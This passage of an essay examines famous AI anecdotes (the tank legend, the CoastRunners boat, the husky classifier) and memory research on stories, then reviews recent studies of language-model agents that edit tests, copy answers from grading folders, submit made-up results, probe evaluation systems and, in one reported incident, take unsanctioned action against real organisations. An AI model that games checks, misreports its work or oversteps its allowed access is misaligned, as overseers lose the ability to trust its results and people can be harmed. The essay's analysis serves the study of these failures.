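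By 2017 the blogger Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was presenting the classifier as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Branwen noticed this when he compared the post with its source. Li and colleagues cite the snow as a "similar case" to the MSTAR background but don't mention that the snow was deliberate.

The people who built the classifier may have contributed to the confusion. Singh's slides for a talk, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, show a series of wolves and huskies with the comment "Only 1 mistake!" before revealing that the model detects snow. This works well in a talk because the audience makes the same error as the people in the study. A report by UCI, Singh's university, describes a classifier that one of his students made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". Readers would conclude that the student had been fooled.

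The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook a shortcut and that an explanation can help them notice it, but it doesn't show that such shortcuts arise by accident. Unlike the tank story, it has a published source, so anyone can correct the mistake by reading the original paper.

### How serious is dataset bias?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. Developers now usually adjust the brightness of each picture, train the classifier on randomly altered copies, and start from a network that has already learned to recognise shapes in a large and varied collection of images. These steps make it harder for a network to succeed by measuring brightness. Branwen adds that ordinary checks would probably expose a network that did this before anyone used it, and that people routinely apply image classifiers in new settings with considerable success.

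This is a good argument against the exact failure in the story, but a weaker one against the general problem. Shaya adjusted the contrast of each image, flipped and shifted the training images at random, and started from a network trained on photographs. These precautions remove overall brightness as a clue but leave texture, and the network still identified most of the missing vehicles from the ground.

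Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because a bias in how people gather data can persist at any size. Results on ATRNet-STAR support this argument. The dataset has six to seven times as many images as MSTAR, yet the background still predicted the vehicle under a random split. More data helps when it breaks the link between the object and its surroundings, for example by showing every vehicle in every place.

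Branwen also points out that in Torralba and Efros's tests on different photograph collections, accuracy dropped but never came close to zero. The same is true of the pneumonia network. But Geirhos and colleagues describe a language model that seemed able to judge arguments until researchers removed superficial cues, such as the word "not", from the test and its accuracy fell to chance. Total failure is therefore possible, though partial failure seems more common.

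Branwen argues that if the problem were serious, people could name many deployed systems that dataset bias had made entirely useless. None of the cases above qualifies, since MSTAR is a benchmark, Dietterich's classifier was a research project, and Zech and colleagues only simulated screening patients. But this standard is too strict, because a system can do harm without being entirely useless. A hospital that bought a pneumonia detector because of its AUC of 0.931 and got 0.815 would miss more cases or raise more false alarms than it had planned for.

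Branwen expects the problem to be self-limiting because a system's mistakes provide new examples for it to learn from, but someone has to notice those mistakes and label them correctly. MSTAR is an example of what can happen without such feedback. According to Liu and colleagues, over half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, more than 20 years after the first warning about its background.

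Branwen worries more about systems with the wrong objective, like the CoastRunners boat, because better data cannot correct them and a more capable algorithm makes them worse. But greater ability can also make a network better at exploiting a flaw in its data. SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1 percent on the full MSTAR images, so the standard score did not show that SARATR-X was extracting more information from the ground in the background.

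## Why a vivid story helps people remember a term

The radar images and chest X-rays are better evidence of dataset bias than the tank story, but the tank story is probably easier to remember. A student could still remember the tanks and forget the term "dataset bias", or remember both and not recognise the same fault in a hospital's X-rays. Researchers have measured memory for stories, knowledge of terms and the ability to recognise new cases, and the benefits differ considerably among the three. Their experiments used product reviews, school texts, psychology terms and urban legends, so applying the results to AI terms is an inference.

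### Stories and figures a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 984 people online about three imaginary products. For each product, people guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, starting from 50 percent. For one product, they read a statistic, such as that 4 out of 13 reviews were positive. For another, they read a single review with a few sentences about the customer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter. They learned nothing more about the third. The next day, they guessed again without being shown the information again.

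At first, the statistics moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points and the stories moved them by 18.3. A day later, the effect had fallen to 5.6 points for the statistics and 12.3 for the stories. When the researchers asked people what they remembered, 61 percent correctly recalled having read a story and whether it was favourable. Only 27 percent could do the same for the statistic, and 7 percent remembered the numbers.

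Graeber and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to interference, in which similar memories get confused with each other. Sets of figures look much alike, while a detail such as stale fish is tied to one restaurant. The gap grew when the researchers raised the number of products from one to three to six, and stories that resembled each other lost more of their effect. People remembered statistics for longer when they had to imagine a typical review to go with them. Emotion does not seem to explain most of the difference, because 49 percent of people still recalled a story correctly when its details were neither good nor bad.

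If AI stories work the same way, someone who hears the tank story along with Torralba and Efros's accuracy figures will probably remember the tanks but forget the figures. A burning boat in a lagoon is hard to confuse with anything else. But if a lecturer told ten stories about game-playing agents that found loopholes, each would be somewhat harder to remember, because the stories would interfere with one another.

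This kind of memory can mislead people. One review is usually weaker evidence than a count of many reviews, yet after a day it had more influence. A person who remembers the boat but no counts may overestimate how common such failures are. False stories may be a particular problem because Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people were more confident in beliefs formed after false stories than after false numbers.

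Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, pooled 150 results from 37 articles to compare stories with essays. On average, people remembered and understood stories better. The effect size, g, was 0.72 for memory and 0.48 for comprehension, where g is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.72 means the average story reader remembered more than about 76 percent of essay readers.

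The individual results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with essays. Only 14 of the 150 results came from tests after a delay. Eight studies tried to control the content of the two texts. Their average advantage for stories was 0.57, with a range of uncertainty from −0.13 to 1.27, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the story form. Mar and colleagues also found some sign that small studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished.

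*Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text* describes an experiment more relevant to teaching AI terms, in which Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 students about the circulatory system through either a story or an essay. According to scores listed by Mar and colleagues, students recalled 34 percent of the material from the story and 30 to 31 percent from the essay. On comprehension, they scored 17 percent with the story and 18 to 20 percent with the essay. With so few students, differences this small could easily be chance, but they give no reason to expect a story to teach facts much better than a plain explanation.

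### Knowing the term and recognising a new case

The best evidence on terms comes from Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*. They taught five psychology terms to 170 students of other subjects. One was "deindividuation", which means losing one's sense of being an individual and, with it, some of the normal restraint on bad behavior. Half the students read each definition six times. The other half read it once without an example and then five times with a different short example each time. One example for deindividuation was warriors who hide their faces behind paint or masks.

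After doing some arithmetic problems, the students matched the terms to their definitions and then sorted 50 examples by the term each one illustrated. Half of the examples were new to all the students. The effect size here is d, which means the same as g.

| Test | Definitions only | Definitions and examples | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms matched to definitions, out of 5 | 3.56 | 3.55 | 0.01 |
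| Examples from the lesson, out of 25 | 11.51 | 14.81 | 0.46 |
| New examples, out of 25 | 12.21 | 14.32 | 0.30 |

Examples made no difference to how well students knew the definitions, but they helped students recognise about two more of 25 new cases.

That gain is less certain than it looks. Before the lesson, the students who would see examples knew slightly more of the definitions (2.49 compared with 2.05). This difference may have been chance, but at d = 0.29 it is almost as large as their later lead on new examples. They also spent about 10 percent longer on the whole study, and Micallef and Newton acknowledge that the extra study time may explain part of the benefit. With 85 students in each group, the experiment had about a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30.

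Micallef and Newton were repeating an experiment by Rawson, Thomas and Jacoby, who had found larger gains on new examples (0.40 and 1.22) in two groups of psychology students. Because both experiments found gains, it is more likely that examples help, although the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

If the result carries over to AI, the CoastRunners story won't help students recite the definition of reward hacking, but it may help them recognise a new case, such as the agent that only appeared to grasp an object. Micallef and Newton's students saw five short examples of each term, though, while a newcomer to AI may hear only one long story, which might help less. Learners may also mistake the story's surface details for part of the concept. The Learning Scientists' *Do Concrete Examples Hinder Learning?* describes this risk for sets of similar examples.

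The students also saw each example next to the definition, which made the connection obvious. The boat, the lagoon and the fire don't suggest the term "reward hacking", and OpenAI's post doesn't use it, so someone could know the post well without learning the term. To connect the story to the term, a teacher has to explain that the game's points are the reward and that the boat collects them by circling, without doing what the designers wanted.

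Other experiments have found less benefit from examples. In the first two experiments of a dissertation, *The effects of examples on learning and memory for expository text passages*, people who read passages with examples did not learn or remember more than people who read a succinct version. Mathematics teachers also disagree about whether concrete examples make an abstract idea harder to grasp. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, repeated a well-known experiment that had favoured abstract examples and found that its result depended on seemingly minor design choices.

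### The fire and the loop

Teachers often use jokes and odd facts to hold a class's attention. Researchers call these "seductive details" when they are interesting but irrelevant to the lesson. Sundararajan and Adesope pooled 58 studies of such details, with more than 7,500 students. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* reports that students learned less when a lesson included them. In Learning & the Brain's *Seductive Details*, Sundararajan calls the effect "fairly small" and tells teachers not to feel too guilty about an occasional distraction.

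A 2026 conference paper, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, combined 177 results from 50 studies and found an average effect on learning of −0.16. On a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. The harm was greatest for comprehension.

The fire on the CoastRunners boat looks like a seductive detail, because the story would illustrate reward hacking without it. The boat would still circle for points and never finish the race. The example depends on the reappearing targets and the scoring rule, although a listener is more likely to remember the fire. If the targets did not reappear, the boat would have no reason to circle, and if the game gave points only for finishing, circling would earn nothing.

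Someone who remembers only that an AI boat caught fire may wrongly conclude that the agent steered badly, when it was very good at what its training rewarded.

Yet the fire has some relevance. Clark and Amodei contrast it with the agent's high score, and this contrast shows how much the score left out. The research on seductive details gives a reason to drop the fire only when the teller doesn't connect it to the score.

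Micallef and Newton suggest asking students why a particular example illustrates the idea, which would show whether they have connected the two. A student who answers that the boat kept crashing has remembered the story but missed the concept.

Video may make this problem worse. *The Seductive Detail Effect in Popular Youtube Instructional Videos* (Tislar, Lehman and Steelman, 2020) tested a YouTube lesson with and without its 36 seductive details. People who saw the full version were less likely to report the lesson's main ideas and more likely to report ideas that were not in the video. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the pooled studies. Still, the boat video has an obvious weakness as a lesson, since it shows the circling and the flames but viewers also need to know how the game awards points.

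### Memorable does not mean persuasive

People also tell these stories to convince others that AI can fail in these ways, but vividness is less reliable for this than for helping people remember a term. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) reports that making information more vivid often has no effect on people's attitudes, and at other times can make them more or less favourable. Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review also found little evidence that vivid information is generally more persuasive.

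This is compatible with the experiment on product reviews. At first, the stories moved people's guesses slightly less than the statistics did. They had more influence only the next day, after people had forgotten most of the statistics. Likewise, the burning boat may be no more convincing than a table of results when people first hear about it, but it may influence them more later because they still remember it.

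### Why people pass a story on

A memorable story won't spread if nobody wants to repeat it. In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, Eriksson and Coultas argue that researchers should study separately whether people choose to hear an urban legend, remember it, and choose to pass it on.

*Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) focused on the choice to pass a story on. In the first study, 63 students at Duke University rated a collection of 112 legends and said how willing they would be to repeat them. Students were more willing to repeat a story if it interested, surprised or disgusted them, if it seemed plausible and if its characters seemed real. They were less willing if it had a rich plot. A moral lesson or practical information made no measurable difference.

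In the second study, 42 students read versions of 12 legends that the researchers had made more or less disgusting. They were most willing to pass on the most disgusting versions, even though they found those versions less plausible. In the third study, legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more of the websites that collect urban legends, which suggests that the students' answers were a fair guide to what people actually repeat.

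The evidence about disgust does not apply to the boat, the creatures or the tanks. The other findings may apply, but call for some caution because the researchers chose 76 of the 112 legends for their disgusting content. Interest, surprise and a simple plot might matter either more or less in stories that computer scientists tell one another.

In Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects*, Heath says that people select legends "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". In the first study, the appearance of truth mattered more than this suggests, since plausibility predicted students' willingness to repeat a story at least as well as disgust did. The tank story is plausible because real classifiers do make the mistake it describes. An expert who knows about bubbles in the alcohol or hospital marks on X-rays has good reason to find it believable, even if the event never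 happened.

Branwen lists a moral among the features the tank story shares with urban legends, but in Heath's study a moral did not help a legend spread. Teachers may be an exception, because they look for stories that illustrate a lesson. If so, the moral would better explain why the tank story appears in textbooks than why people repeat it in conversation.

### The three stories compared

The stories share several features that could help people remember and repeat them, though not to the same degree.

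| Feature | Boat | Evolved creatures | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal | Finish a race | Move quickly | Find hidden tanks |
| Reversal | It circles in a lagoon and outscores people | It falls over and counts as fast | It is perfect at first, then no better than chance |
| Short explanation | Points came from targets, not from finishing | Falling counted as speed | Tanks and weather went together in the photographs |
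| Who looks foolish | The researchers who tell the story | The programmer who tells the story | The army and its unnamed experts |
| Video | Yes | Yes, of the falling creatures | No |

A familiar goal probably helps people understand a story as well as remember it. Mar and colleagues suggest that stories are easy to follow because they resemble everyday life, in which people pursue goals and meet obstacles, so readers can fill in what a writer leaves out. Their pooled results do not test this theory. It fits the boat story particularly well because listeners already know that a racing boat is supposed to finish, so the teller only has to explain the score for them to see how it differs from the goal. To follow the tank story, listeners must also know that the network learned from labelled photographs.

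People can see the boat and the falling creatures fail, but the tank network's failure is only a list of wrong answers, so the teller needs a scene in which somebody discovers what went wrong. This may be why the tank story's endings vary so much, from new photographs at the Pentagon to robot tanks that fire at everything. A dramatic discovery adds the surprise that made Heath's students more willing to repeat a story.

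Most of the explanations fit in a sentence, but to explain the twitching swimmers properly, a teller has to describe how the simulator's errors built up. Saying that the creatures "exploited a bug" is much easier and still accurate, but it doesn't tell the listener what the bug was. The students' dislike of rich plots suggests that the story of the falling creatures should spread more easily than the story of the swimmers. It may also help explain why people merge the two.

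All three stories make experts look foolish, but Clark, Amodei and Sims were describing their own mistakes. The tank story makes fun of other people, who never get to reply. Kaufman suspected that it was popular partly because it lets listeners feel superior. Heath's second study gives this some support, since students were slightly more willing to repeat stories that made them feel joy or contempt. But they were no more willing when the main character suffered more or lost more dignity, so the Pentagon's embarrassment may not add much to the story's appeal by itself. The story may also spread because it fits a stereotype about wasteful military projects. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) list agreement with stereotypes among five kinds of content that help stories spread.

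The joke in the tank story is more instructive than the fire on the boat. Fraser's punchline is about a costly machine for telling sunshine from cloud, which is exactly what the network learned to do, so someone who remembers only the joke still remembers the concept.

The tank story has spread since at least the early 1990s without video, so video cannot be essential. The other two stories have video, which also lets people check the details. Someone who has forgotten what the boat did can watch it again, but no one can check whether the tanks stood in sunshine or under cloud.

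The retellings are a poor guide to which details people remember. Tanks appear in nearly every version that Branwen collected, but someone searching for a tank story could have missed versions about ships or aircraft. Writers who kept the boat's crashes, such as Meigs, may have worked from a written account instead of from memory.

An experiment could test more directly whether vivid stories help people remember AI terms. Researchers could teach newcomers the definition of reward hacking, then give one group the full boat story, another the same story without the fire, and a third the definition again. A week later, everyone would explain the term and decide which new cases are reward hacking. Some cases would only look similar, such as a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead.

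If the earlier results carry over, all three groups would know the definition about equally well, and the two groups given a story would recognise more new cases than the group without one. The harm from the fire would be harder to detect. An 80 percent chance of finding an effect as small as 0.16 would require about 600 people in each group, compared with about 175 for an effect of 0.30.

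## How a favourite example shapes what a term is taken to mean

A person who learned "reward hacking" from the CoastRunners boat will later have to decide whether the term fits a case that doesn't involve a boat or a game. The definition helps, but people also compare the new case with the one they know. This comparison can mislead them, because accidental features of the first example may seem essential.

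### Judging new cases by an old one

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists rely heavily on this kind of comparison. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a research community is united mainly by agreement on certain model achievements, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry, which he called exemplars. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, an exemplar suggests new problems and ways to solve them, and scientists judge a proposed solution by how closely it resembles the exemplar. Kuhn held that no set of rules can replace this sense of similarity, much as people can see a family likeness without being able to state a rule for it.

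An exemplar can also change what counts as a fault. Many people in the seventeenth century faulted Newton's account of gravity because it gave no mechanism by which one body could pull on another at a distance. After Newton's theory had become the model, the same gap was not considered a fault in Coulomb's law of electric attraction, and the law's similarity to Newton's equation counted in its favour.

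Kuhn also applied the idea to the meaning of words. According to Kuukkanen's *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2010), Kuhn argued that similarities and dissimilarities between cases fix a term's extension, the set of things it applies to. If so, a learner needs to see cases the term doesn't apply to as well as cases it does. The tank network would be a useful contrast for someone who knows only the boat, because it also did the wrong thing even though its makers had given it the right task.

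The choice of example matters more when a term's definition leaves more of its meaning open. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi contrasts two kinds of model. The first is a verb that a grammar book conjugates to show a rule. Another verb would do as well, and a student could learn from the rule alone. The second is a court decision in the common law, which later judges extend to new situations and whose original details continue to matter.

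"Reward hacking" has a definition, so in principle any example that fits it could replace the boat. But the definition refers to what the designer did not intend, and designers rarely write down everything they intend. Where the intention is unclear, people have to compare new cases with examples they already know. They will easily recognise DeepMind's small grid version of the boat race as reward hacking. A program that invents its own test results also fits the definition, but it is harder to recognise because it looks nothing like a boat going in circles.

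Kuhn was writing about successful research and trained scientists. His work therefore gives a reason to expect this effect among newcomers who hear a story of failure, but no evidence of how large the effect is.

### How one bank came to stand for money laundering

Nichols (1997) comes closer to measuring how an example shapes a term's meaning. *Social Problems as Landmark Narratives* uses newspaper coverage to examine how a single bank became the standard example of money laundering in the United States. Nichols calls a case that comes to define a social problem a "landmark narrative".

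In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers to foreign banks, and agreed to a fine of $500,000. The law required a form for cash transactions above $10,000. Money laundering, which means hiding criminal profits by mixing them with legitimate business, is different from failing to file these forms, and at the time it was not a crime in its own right.

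Newspapers soon treated the two as the same. Officials told them that the law was meant to expose drug dealers and that large amounts of small notes arriving from Switzerland looked like laundering. Then the *Boston Globe* reported that the Angiulos, a reputed crime family, had bought nearly $2 million in cashier's checks from the bank, which filed no reports. Other papers described paper bags full of cash.

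Nichols counted 38 stories about the bank in three national newspapers during 1985 and 1986. No other bank had more than seven. Crocker National Bank appeared in four, although it had failed to report $3.9 billion and a Treasury official called its violations "much worse" than Boston's. Bank of America appeared in three, despite receiving a record civil penalty of $4.75 million. Many articles also treated the Boston case as the beginning of the problem, although Chemical Bank had faced criminal charges in 1977 and a Miami bank had already admitted laundering more than $94 million.

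The case had practical effects. Monthly reports of cash transactions by banks rose from about 68,000 in 1985 to more than 270,000 a year later. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, and two leading supporters of the change, including the attorney general, named the Boston case as one of their chief reasons.

The counts are good evidence that attention was very uneven, but weaker evidence that the story produced the law, because a presidential commission had already recommended such a law in 1984. Bank of America's count may be low simply because its penalty came almost a year after the Boston plea, when newspapers had probably lost interest. Nichols concedes that fully establishing why Boston became the landmark would require knowing how reporters and officials had viewed every other candidate.

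Like the Boston case, the boat eclipsed older examples, including Sims's creatures, and its most memorable details are not the ones that make it an instance of the term. Someone who pictures reward hacking as a burning boat may overlook a false entry in a report, just as someone who pictures money laundering as gangsters with paper bags may overlook a bank with unfiled forms and respectable customers. But the boat is a better example of its term than the Boston bank was, because it did exactly what the definition of reward hacking describes. The bank's offence was failing to file forms, which newspapers exaggerated into something worse.

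### Many cases instead of one

Collecting many examples is one way to reduce the influence of a single one. Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples had 30 entries when she posted it in April 2018. She merged earlier lists by Branwen, Lehman and others into one spreadsheet and added a form for new submissions. Readers had contributed 20 more by the time she reviewed the project, and Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours creating and maintaining the list, and thought it appealed to people partly because the examples were fun to read.

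Krakovna admitted that specification gaming was a somewhat vague category, so she limited her list to clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely surprising or poor.

The list therefore defines the term by example, but readers see 60 clear cases and none of the submissions that Krakovna turned down, which would have shown where she drew the line. Leaving out the doubtful cases also makes the category look more clear-cut than she thought it was.

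She wanted many examples because people who hear about one case often reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. Each loophole seems obvious afterwards, but she found that people had a much harder time giving this reply to fifty of them.

A robot arm meant to stack Lego blocks shows why the first reply is tempting. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. The designers could require the top face to be above the bottom one, but they would also need to require the red block to line up with the blue one, and it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

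Suppose a designer has a 95 percent chance of spotting any particular loophole in advance. A task with one loophole will then be safe 95 percent of the time. If a task has fifty, and the chances are independent, the designer will catch them all only about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

This arithmetic supports Krakovna only if one task has many loopholes. Her fifty cases came from many different tasks, each of which may have had just one or two. Designers repeatedly failed to foresee what their systems would do, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have thought of everything, but the list doesn't show that patching any particular task is hopeless.

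### The boat and Q*bert

Sorting the cases also helped Krakovna separate two kinds of fault. She used "reward gaming" for cases where the designer chose the wrong reward function, and "reward tampering" for cases where the reward function was badly implemented or could be interfered with from within the agent's environment.

The boat is an example of reward gaming. CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets, as its makers intended, and the mistake was using those points to measure how well the agent raced. Her example of reward tampering is an agent that played Q*bert, an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. The agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. No designer had chosen to reward this, so fixing the bug would be enough, without changing the scoring rules.

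A practical test is whether the program calculated the score its author intended. The boat game did, but Q*bert and Feldt's aircraft software did not. In Feldt's software, the number for the stress on the plane rolled over to zero. Sims's twitching swimmers are harder to classify, because the program measured their speed correctly but calculated their movement incorrectly.

When Krakovna wrote her review, she knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivered its reward. She thought this was probably because agents at the time could do so little. An agent playing Q*bert, for example, can move in a few directions but cannot open the file that stores its score.

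The 2020 DeepMind post moved "reward tampering" closer to this missing case. Krakovna and colleagues treat simulator bugs as mistaken assumptions in the task specification, and use "reward tampering" for agents changing the objective, whether it is stored in a computer or in a person's head. One of their examples is an imaginary traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that it can satisfy them more easily. The term's leading example had changed, and by this standard the Q*bert bug might not count as tampering.

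### What language models exploit

Language models that work as agents can run commands and edit files, so they can do much that the agents in Krakovna's review could not. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing a set of tests. NIST, the American standards agency, reported in December 2025 that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had seen models change the tests or the scoring code and obtain the answers used to check their work. NIST also reported that another evaluator, Scale AI, had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

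*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up code. Every task could be solved honestly, but most also had a shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It found the answers in a folder meant for the grading program and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report how well it performed. It read the checking program, which tested only for the presence of three numbers and a file, and submitted made-up numbers with an empty file.

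Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine newer models on 20 problems from large software projects, including Linux. The projects had long since fixed these problems, so Gui removed the later fixes from the test copies and cut off internet access. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still looked for the answers, first in the project's history and then in the storage underneath it or elsewhere on the disk. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged action was a search of installed software during a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

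The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behavior in hacking exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

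| Study | How often | What the models wrote about it | How the researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 0 to 13.9 percent of scored tasks, depending on the model | A stated reason in 72 percent of exploits, often efficiency | Fixed rules applied to a log of commands and files |
| AISI | 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs | When asked, called it wrong less than half the time | An AI monitor that read each run |
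| Gui | Nearly every model, mostly on the hardest tasks | Some recognised a test and carried on | Examination of the recorded runs |

Specification gaming also occurs outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involved no code. Every model they tested exploited the specification at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings.

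They also found that training a model to reason by reinforcement learning substantially increased the rate. Thaman found the same pattern in two models with a common base. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples, exploited 0.6 percent of tasks, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, which had learned by reinforcement. The later training of the two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Together, though, the studies are fairly strong evidence that this kind of training contributes. Gui goes further and argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but Gui studied only the behaviour of the finished models.

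Greater capability explains the differences less well. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, but NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because the tasks and training were different.

These experiments also test the reply that designers can just close the loopholes. Thaman closed them by checking each step, protecting the grading files and limiting what the models could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Patching worked well, but part of the drop may have come from removing the opportunity, since a model can't copy from a folder that has been removed. Gui also counted failed attempts, and found that models still tried other routes when the usual ones were closed. One model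 recalled that the real project had a fix, tried to download it and, when the network was blocked, worked out a solution from the code.

### What the old stories leave out

The boat, the evolved creatures and the tanks suggest that such failures are funny, easy to see, harmless and caused by a designer's carelessness. The recent cases differ on each point.

Anyone who watched the boat could see that it wasn't racing, but cheating is harder to see when a model invents the numbers in an honest-looking report or copies a correct answer. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had too many records of model runs to read by hand, so it used other AI models to search them for cheating. Such methods miss some cases, and AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds. Thaman found no exploits in 50 runs that the rules had not flagged, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of a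 few percent, which would matter a great deal when the measured rate is itself only a few percent.

Nobody asked whether the boat's agent knew better, because it could not describe what it was doing, but a language model can be asked. In AISI's tests, models often did not admit to cheating, and when they did, they often described it as allowed. Sometimes they may have really misunderstood the rules, but in other runs a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small test of five models, found that o3 often hacked the task even when instructed not to. Someone who has only the boat in mind might assume that a clear instruction would solve the problem.

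Carelessness still contributes to these failures, but it explains less. AISI's most striking case began when evaluators accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. Gui, by contrast, had prepared the environment carefully, and the models searched it anyway.

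Agents can also act outside a simulation, with consequences that the boat's circling did not have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI's security team discovered this on 28 July 2026 from unusual data transfers leaving its systems. The whole incident may not count as reward hacking, since unsanctioned action can have other causes.

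Some failures are too dull to become stories. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, counts the neglect of any unmeasured quality as reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that passes every test but is very hard for the next programmer to understand. This failure would probably not have met Krakovna's requirement of a clear hack, but it could be more common in everyday use than stolen answers.

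### The examples that recent reports use

Technical reports now seem to prefer other examples to the boat. NIST introduces the subject with language models that change tests and look up answers. Thaman takes the definition of specification gaming from the 2020 DeepMind post, which includes the boat, but illustrates it with o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the models that hacked a chess match. Neither Gui nor AISI mentions the boat. Even in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the Lego blocks as their first example from AI and the boat only later, to explain reward shaping.

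Teaching material may be changing more slowly. Broadview Press built its 2025 handout for students around the boat, which a beginner can understand without knowing what a test suite is. A few reports and one handout are too small a sample to show what most courses do.

The newer cases could also narrow the term. Many involve programming, and many reports call the behavior "cheating", a word that suggests a broken rule and perhaps an intention to deceive. AISI uses it for actions that are out of scope or forbidden, and says it does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. NIST considers only whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, not what the model understood. The boat clearly meets NIST's standard but is a doubtful case under AISI's, because nobody had told the agent not to circle.

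Gui had to make an even finer distinction. Gui counted it as honest work when a model looked through a project's full history with a routine command, even if that happened to reveal a later fix, but not when the model searched for the fix on purpose. Gui mentions no instruction telling the models to avoid such sources, so a reader could reasonably call some of the attempts resourceful.

### Variety without frequency

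Like the 2018 collection of evolution anecdotes, Krakovna's list shows variety but not frequency, because it leaves out ordinary runs. AISI's figures include ordinary runs. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent.

Even proper rates can be hard to compare. Gui reports whether a model made any attempt at a task in three runs, while AISI counts each run separately. If a model cheats in 14.1 percent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in three is

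1 − (1 − 0.141)³ ≈ 0.37

The same behavior would therefore appear as 14 percent in one study and 37 percent in the other. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state what they are counting, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit and whether the model could see the tests. They should also say whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole.

The difficulty of the tasks matters too. In Thaman's experiments, exploits were rare when a model had only one or two linked tasks, but rose sharply when it had five. Thaman points out that the fifth step was the first one the models could not check for themselves. All 13 models also exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and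 Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, though either increase alone could be due to chance. Testing those two models only on the standard versions would have produced no examples of reward hacking to report.

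## When an illustrative story turns out to be unverified

Nobody can rerun the experiment in the tank story, whereas researchers can rerun a language model to check how often it cheats. Since 1992, some people who tell the story have warned that it may be a legend, and they disagree about whether that is a reason to stop telling it.

### Does it matter whether the story is true?

Fraser thought it didn't matter whether the tank story was true, because he considered it a perfect illustration of the biggest problem with neural networks. He was concerned with opacity rather than dataset bias, arguing that a network with more than a few dozen neurons is virtually impossible to analyse, so nobody can tell whether it is "cheating". Null and Lobur draw the same conclusion from the story in their textbook but put the limit at 10 to 20 neurons.

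A made-up story can illustrate dataset bias, but it can't show that networks are hard to analyse, or at what size they become so. Even if the tank story were true, it would be slight evidence against Fraser's claim, because someone in it works out what the network has learned.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen asks whether people should keep telling the story as a "noble lie" and answers that they should not. Fiction such as the *Terminator* films already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk, in Branwen's view, and the tank story has three further faults:

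- It says nothing about how common or serious dataset bias is.
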